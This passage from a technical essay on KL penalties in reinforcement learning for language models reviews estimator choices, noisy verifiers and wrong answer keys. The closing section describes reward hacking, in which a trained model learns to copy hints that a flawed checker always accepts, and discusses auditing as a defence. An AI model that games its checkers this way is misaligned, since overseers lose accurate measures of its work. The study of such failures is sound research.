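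*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for removing the KL penalty. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing distance makes little sense. The paper adds its other changes one at a time and reports accuracy after each, but removing the penalty is not one of these steps.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested removing KL regularization. Runs without it had better average benchmark scores and longer responses than runs with a KL term in either the reward or the loss. The researchers also valued having one less model to run and one less setting to tune.

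By 2026, omitting the KL penalty had become common practice, according to Lu, Huang and colleagues (*PrAg-PO*, 2026). They report that those who favor omitting it worry that the penalty keeps the model too close to the reference policy. That worry is about lost progress and applies whether or not the reward is accurate.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none. The final model trained on all its domains in a single reinforcement learning stage. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty, and a reward for consistent language. General tasks used a reward model that wrote out its judgments, with separate grading criteria for each prompt.

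The proxy-reliability rationale predicts this pattern, but mathematics differs from general conversation in more than its reward. The responses are longer, variety matters less, and the policy may have more to learn. The gradient-regularization experiment described earlier is better evidence because it changed only the source of the reward, and the KL penalty helped only when a language model judged the answers.

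Some limits on how the policy changes remain even without the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also drops a below-average response from an update if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. Like the limits on each update in PPO and GRPO, this rule slows the policy's movement but doesn't cap its total distance from the reference policy.

### Savings and long responses

Dropping the penalty saves enough memory and computation to matter on its own. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes of memory, and measuring KL requires running every sampled response through it. Enforcing the limit therefore uses more computation, which reverses the argument from computation. A developer who wanted to save resources could drop the penalty even if the reward were unreliable.

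Total KL also grows with the length of the response. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 300-token summary and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. A total KL budget that suits summaries would therefore end a reasoning model's training almost at once.

Yet an ideal policy would not need to move far from the reference policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy for a given λ multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/λ) and leaves the relative probabilities of the right answers unchanged. The table gives its accuracy on problems that the reference policy solves 10% or 1% of the time.

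| λ | Accuracy, starting from 10% | Accuracy, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | Above 99.99% | Above 99.99% |

Even perfect accuracy takes only 2.3 nats in the first case and 4.6 in the second. With an exact reward, a moderate KL penalty should therefore be unnecessary but nearly harmless. If it does noticeable harm, the cause must be how real training reaches its policy. A network can't raise the probability of right answers on each problem separately, and changes in style or length add to K without improving the answers.

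The benefit of dropping the KL penalty in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for the proxy-reliability rationale than it first appears. An accurate reward explains why a developer can safely remove the penalty, but not why removing it should improve the model's accuracy.

### When the KL penalty does not penalize KL

Another possible reason for the harm is that many training programs don't optimize the KL penalty correctly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common ways of estimating KL from sampled tokens. Let x be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimators are

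K1 = −log x

K3 = x − 1 − log x.

The k1 and k3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence over tokens sampled from the current policy. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

A good estimate of KL can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes tokens with a high estimate less likely, or add it to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiate it directly.

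Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, but the current policy gives it only 0.0005, so x is 1,000. A KL penalty should make this token more likely again. The table shows what each version does when the policy samples the token, with the strength of the push in multiples of λ. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Effect on the token's probability | Training |
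|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Raises it, strength 6.9 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Lowers it, strength 1 | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Lowers it, strength 992 | Collapses |
| K3 | Loss | Raises it, strength 999 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. With K1 in the loss, every sampled token gets the same push, and these pushes cancel on average, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With K3 in the reward, a token that has become much too rare gets a huge penalty and becomes rarer still, which drives the policy away from the reference. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, pulls the policy back toward the reference, but it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped.

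Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with an exact answer check. Putting K3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every λ they tried, from 0.05 to 1. At λ = 0.05, the correct version was more accurate on mathematics tests than the other stable version, by a relative 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On college science questions, which were not part of the training, it was better by 19% and 4%.

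So some of the harm that developers attribute to KL comes from the estimator. Published values of λ are also hard to compare, because λ = 0.1 can restrain training in one program and amount to λ = 0 with added noise in another.

Accuracy was also higher at lower λ with both stable versions, so a bad estimator is only part of the explanation. The ideal policy would show some of this effect, since λ = 1 and λ = 0.3 are strong penalties when the reward is 0 or 1. Below λ = 0.1, the ideal policy loses almost nothing to the penalty, so any further gain from lowering λ must come from the training process.

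Training often uses responses written by a slightly older version of the policy, which causes a further bias. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for it by multiplying K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. The large terms cancel in the gradient of this product. If the older policy gave the token in the example a probability of 0.001, the push falls from 999 to about 3.5. According to DeepSeek, the uncorrected estimator produced noisy updates that could accumulate and make the model's responses worse. DeepSeek reports its finding about mathematics alongside this correction, which suggests that a weak penalty can still be best when developers estimate KL properly.

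### KL limits with an exact answer check

Proxy error may not be the only reason to limit KL, because the penalty also seems to help when answers can be checked exactly. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, kept the penalty while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mostly checkable tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The researchers found that the penalty helped to keep training stable and the responses varied. They argue that recipes without KL usually start from a base model that has not yet learned to write long reasoning and so has to change a great deal, whereas their model already wrote coherent reasoning.

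ProRL reports that a fixed reference policy eventually slows progress, because the KL penalty takes up more of the objective as the trained policy moves away from the reference. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference policy because they had refitted the reward model, but ProRL does so without any change in the reward. In ProRL, the policy's speed of change seems to matter more than its total distance from the starting model.

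Shah and colleagues found a more specific benefit in asynchronous training, where some computers generate responses while others update the policy. This reduces waiting time, but the responses come from an out-of-date policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with responses that could be 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training could become unstable without a KL penalty, but λ = 0.005 kept it stable with either of the two sound versions. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on mathematics problems.

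The KL penalty helped on Countdown because it allowed developers to use a faster but less accurate training process. A developer who generated fresh responses for every update might not need it. Distrust of the reward does not explain the benefit, because a program can check a Countdown solution exactly. The usual rationale based on computation does not explain it either, because the penalty did not represent the effort of finding better answers.

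Performance can also rise and then fall when the answer check is sound. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on a fixed set of 8,500 mathematics problems. With the usual single prompt format, the models' accuracy on separate benchmarks eventually collapsed because of ordinary overfitting rather than overoptimization. To counter this, they varied the instructions and answer formats during training, without a KL penalty. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method's best average score over five benchmarks was 45.2%, against 44.1% for DAPO and 42.6% for ordinary GRPO.

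For a developer with an exact check, a small λ is therefore useful mainly for stability and variety, and other methods may provide these better.

### Random errors in the checker

Few checks are exact, as the studies of repeated sampling showed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when a checker makes random errors during training. They summarize its quality by

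J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that flips a coin has J = 0. In their model of GRPO without a KL penalty, any J above zero eventually leads to perfect accuracy, with errors only slowing the process, while any J below zero leads to complete failure.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with λ = 0, and randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

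| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agreed with the model in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

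Rad and colleagues also worked out what a KL penalty would do, although they did not test it. With the penalty, training would settle at a point between the reference policy and the extreme it would otherwise reach. This point would be more accurate than the reference policy if J is positive and less accurate if J is negative. Changing λ would change how far the point is from the reference policy, but not whether it is more or less accurate.

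The earlier formula for the ideal policy gives a simple version of this result. If errors are random, a right answer earns J more reward on average than a wrong one, so the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by e^(J/λ). If the reference policy is right 12.8% of the time and λ = 0.1, accuracy rises to 75% when J is 0.3 and falls to 5% when J is −0.1. With λ = 1, the same values of J give accuracies of 16.5% and 11.7%.

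In this model, the best λ is zero for any positive J, however noisy the checker is, and for a negative J it is best not to train at all. While J is positive, reaching the same accuracy with a noisier checker takes a smaller λ, because the errors shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. The idea that a worse proxy needs a tighter KL limit therefore holds only if the errors are not random.

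### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also work perfectly but compare responses with a wrong answer key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of wrong key. If the model never produces the key's wrong answer, no response earns a reward and the problem is wasted, but if it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake.

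A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the answer keys replaced by wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Its average score on six benchmarks was 24.8% before training. The score rose to 38.2% with 10% of the keys wrong and to 35.0% with 70% wrong, but fell to 21.7% with 90% wrong. The correct keys apparently taught the model enough to make up for many wrong ones.

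They also give a formula for the share of wrong keys at which training starts to fail:

critical share = (a − λΔ) / (a + b).

Here a is how strongly problems with correct keys push the policy toward right answers on the mislabeled problems, and b is how strongly the wrong keys push it toward wrong answers. Δ is the log of the ratio between the right answer's probability and the wrong answer's under the reference policy. As written, the formula implies that a KL penalty makes training less tolerant of wrong keys when the reference policy favors the right answer.

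That sign appears to be wrong. The derivation treats the penalty as a constant push against the right answer, but a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. If L is the current log ratio of right to wrong, the pull is proportional to λ(L − Δ). It is zero at the start and favors the right answer once L has dropped below Δ. Training settles where this pull balances the push from the answer keys, and the right answer remains the likelier one as long as the share of wrong keys is below

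(a + λΔ) / (a + b).

Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that the reference policy makes the right answer three times as likely as the wrong one, so Δ is 1.1. Without a penalty, the critical share is 50%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 55.5% under the corrected formula and falls to 44.5% under the published one. The corrected formula agrees with Rad and colleagues' result that KL pulls the policy toward the reference from either side. This pull also limits the policy's accuracy when most keys are right.

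The experiments can't settle the question because Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.001 throughout. In this example, a penalty this small would move the critical share by about 0.05 percentage points.

### Errors that the checker always accepts

Random errors are a mild problem because no wrong answer is accepted consistently, whereas a program that exploits a missing test passes every time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study consistent errors in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assuming that the checker accepts every right answer and always accepts certain wrong ones.

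A KL penalty provably limits how much the policy can change. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the policy's KL divergence from the reference, K, never exceeds (1 − p)/λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient and p is the share of responses that the checker accepts at the start. The probability of an error that the checker accepts can then change by at most √(K/2).

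These bounds are too loose to help much in practice. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses at the start. With λ = 0.1, K can reach 4 nats, where the second bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points, K has to stay below 0.02 nats, which requires a λ of 20. With a penalty that strong, even the ideal policy would raise the acceptance rate only to about 61%.

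The penalty also can't control the direction of the change. Suppose the checker accepts both answers A and B, but only one is right. The rewards, the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence are the same whichever one is right. Any rule that uses only this information therefore makes the same update either way, so if it shifts probability from B to A, it helps if A is right and does harm if B is right. Moya and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes sacrificing right answers. A more detailed training log would not help, because it would contain the same verdicts.

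In their language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

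If the fine-tuned model reproduced the mix in its examples, J was about 0.57 at the start. J could not become negative, because the checker accepted every right answer. Training with such a checker would have steadily improved the model if the checker's errors had been random. Average error rates therefore don't determine the outcome of training when the policy can learn which errors always pass.

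Under the same assumption, the KL distance would have distinguished a better policy from a worse one. A policy that produced only accepted answers and kept the reference policy's ratio of right answers to copied hints would be right half the time, at a distance of 0.51 nats. The trained policy earned almost the same reward but was at least 1.06 nats away. In theory, any positive λ favors the first policy, although training might not find it. But the penalty would help only by restoring the reference policy's ratio. If the policy had already learned to prefer right answers, the same penalty would have undone some of that progress.

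To do better than the reference policy's ratio, a developer needs to know which accepted answers are right. Selective KL penalties similarly need other reward models to identify suspicious responses. Moya and colleagues audited the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely, without slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the test answers were right, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.
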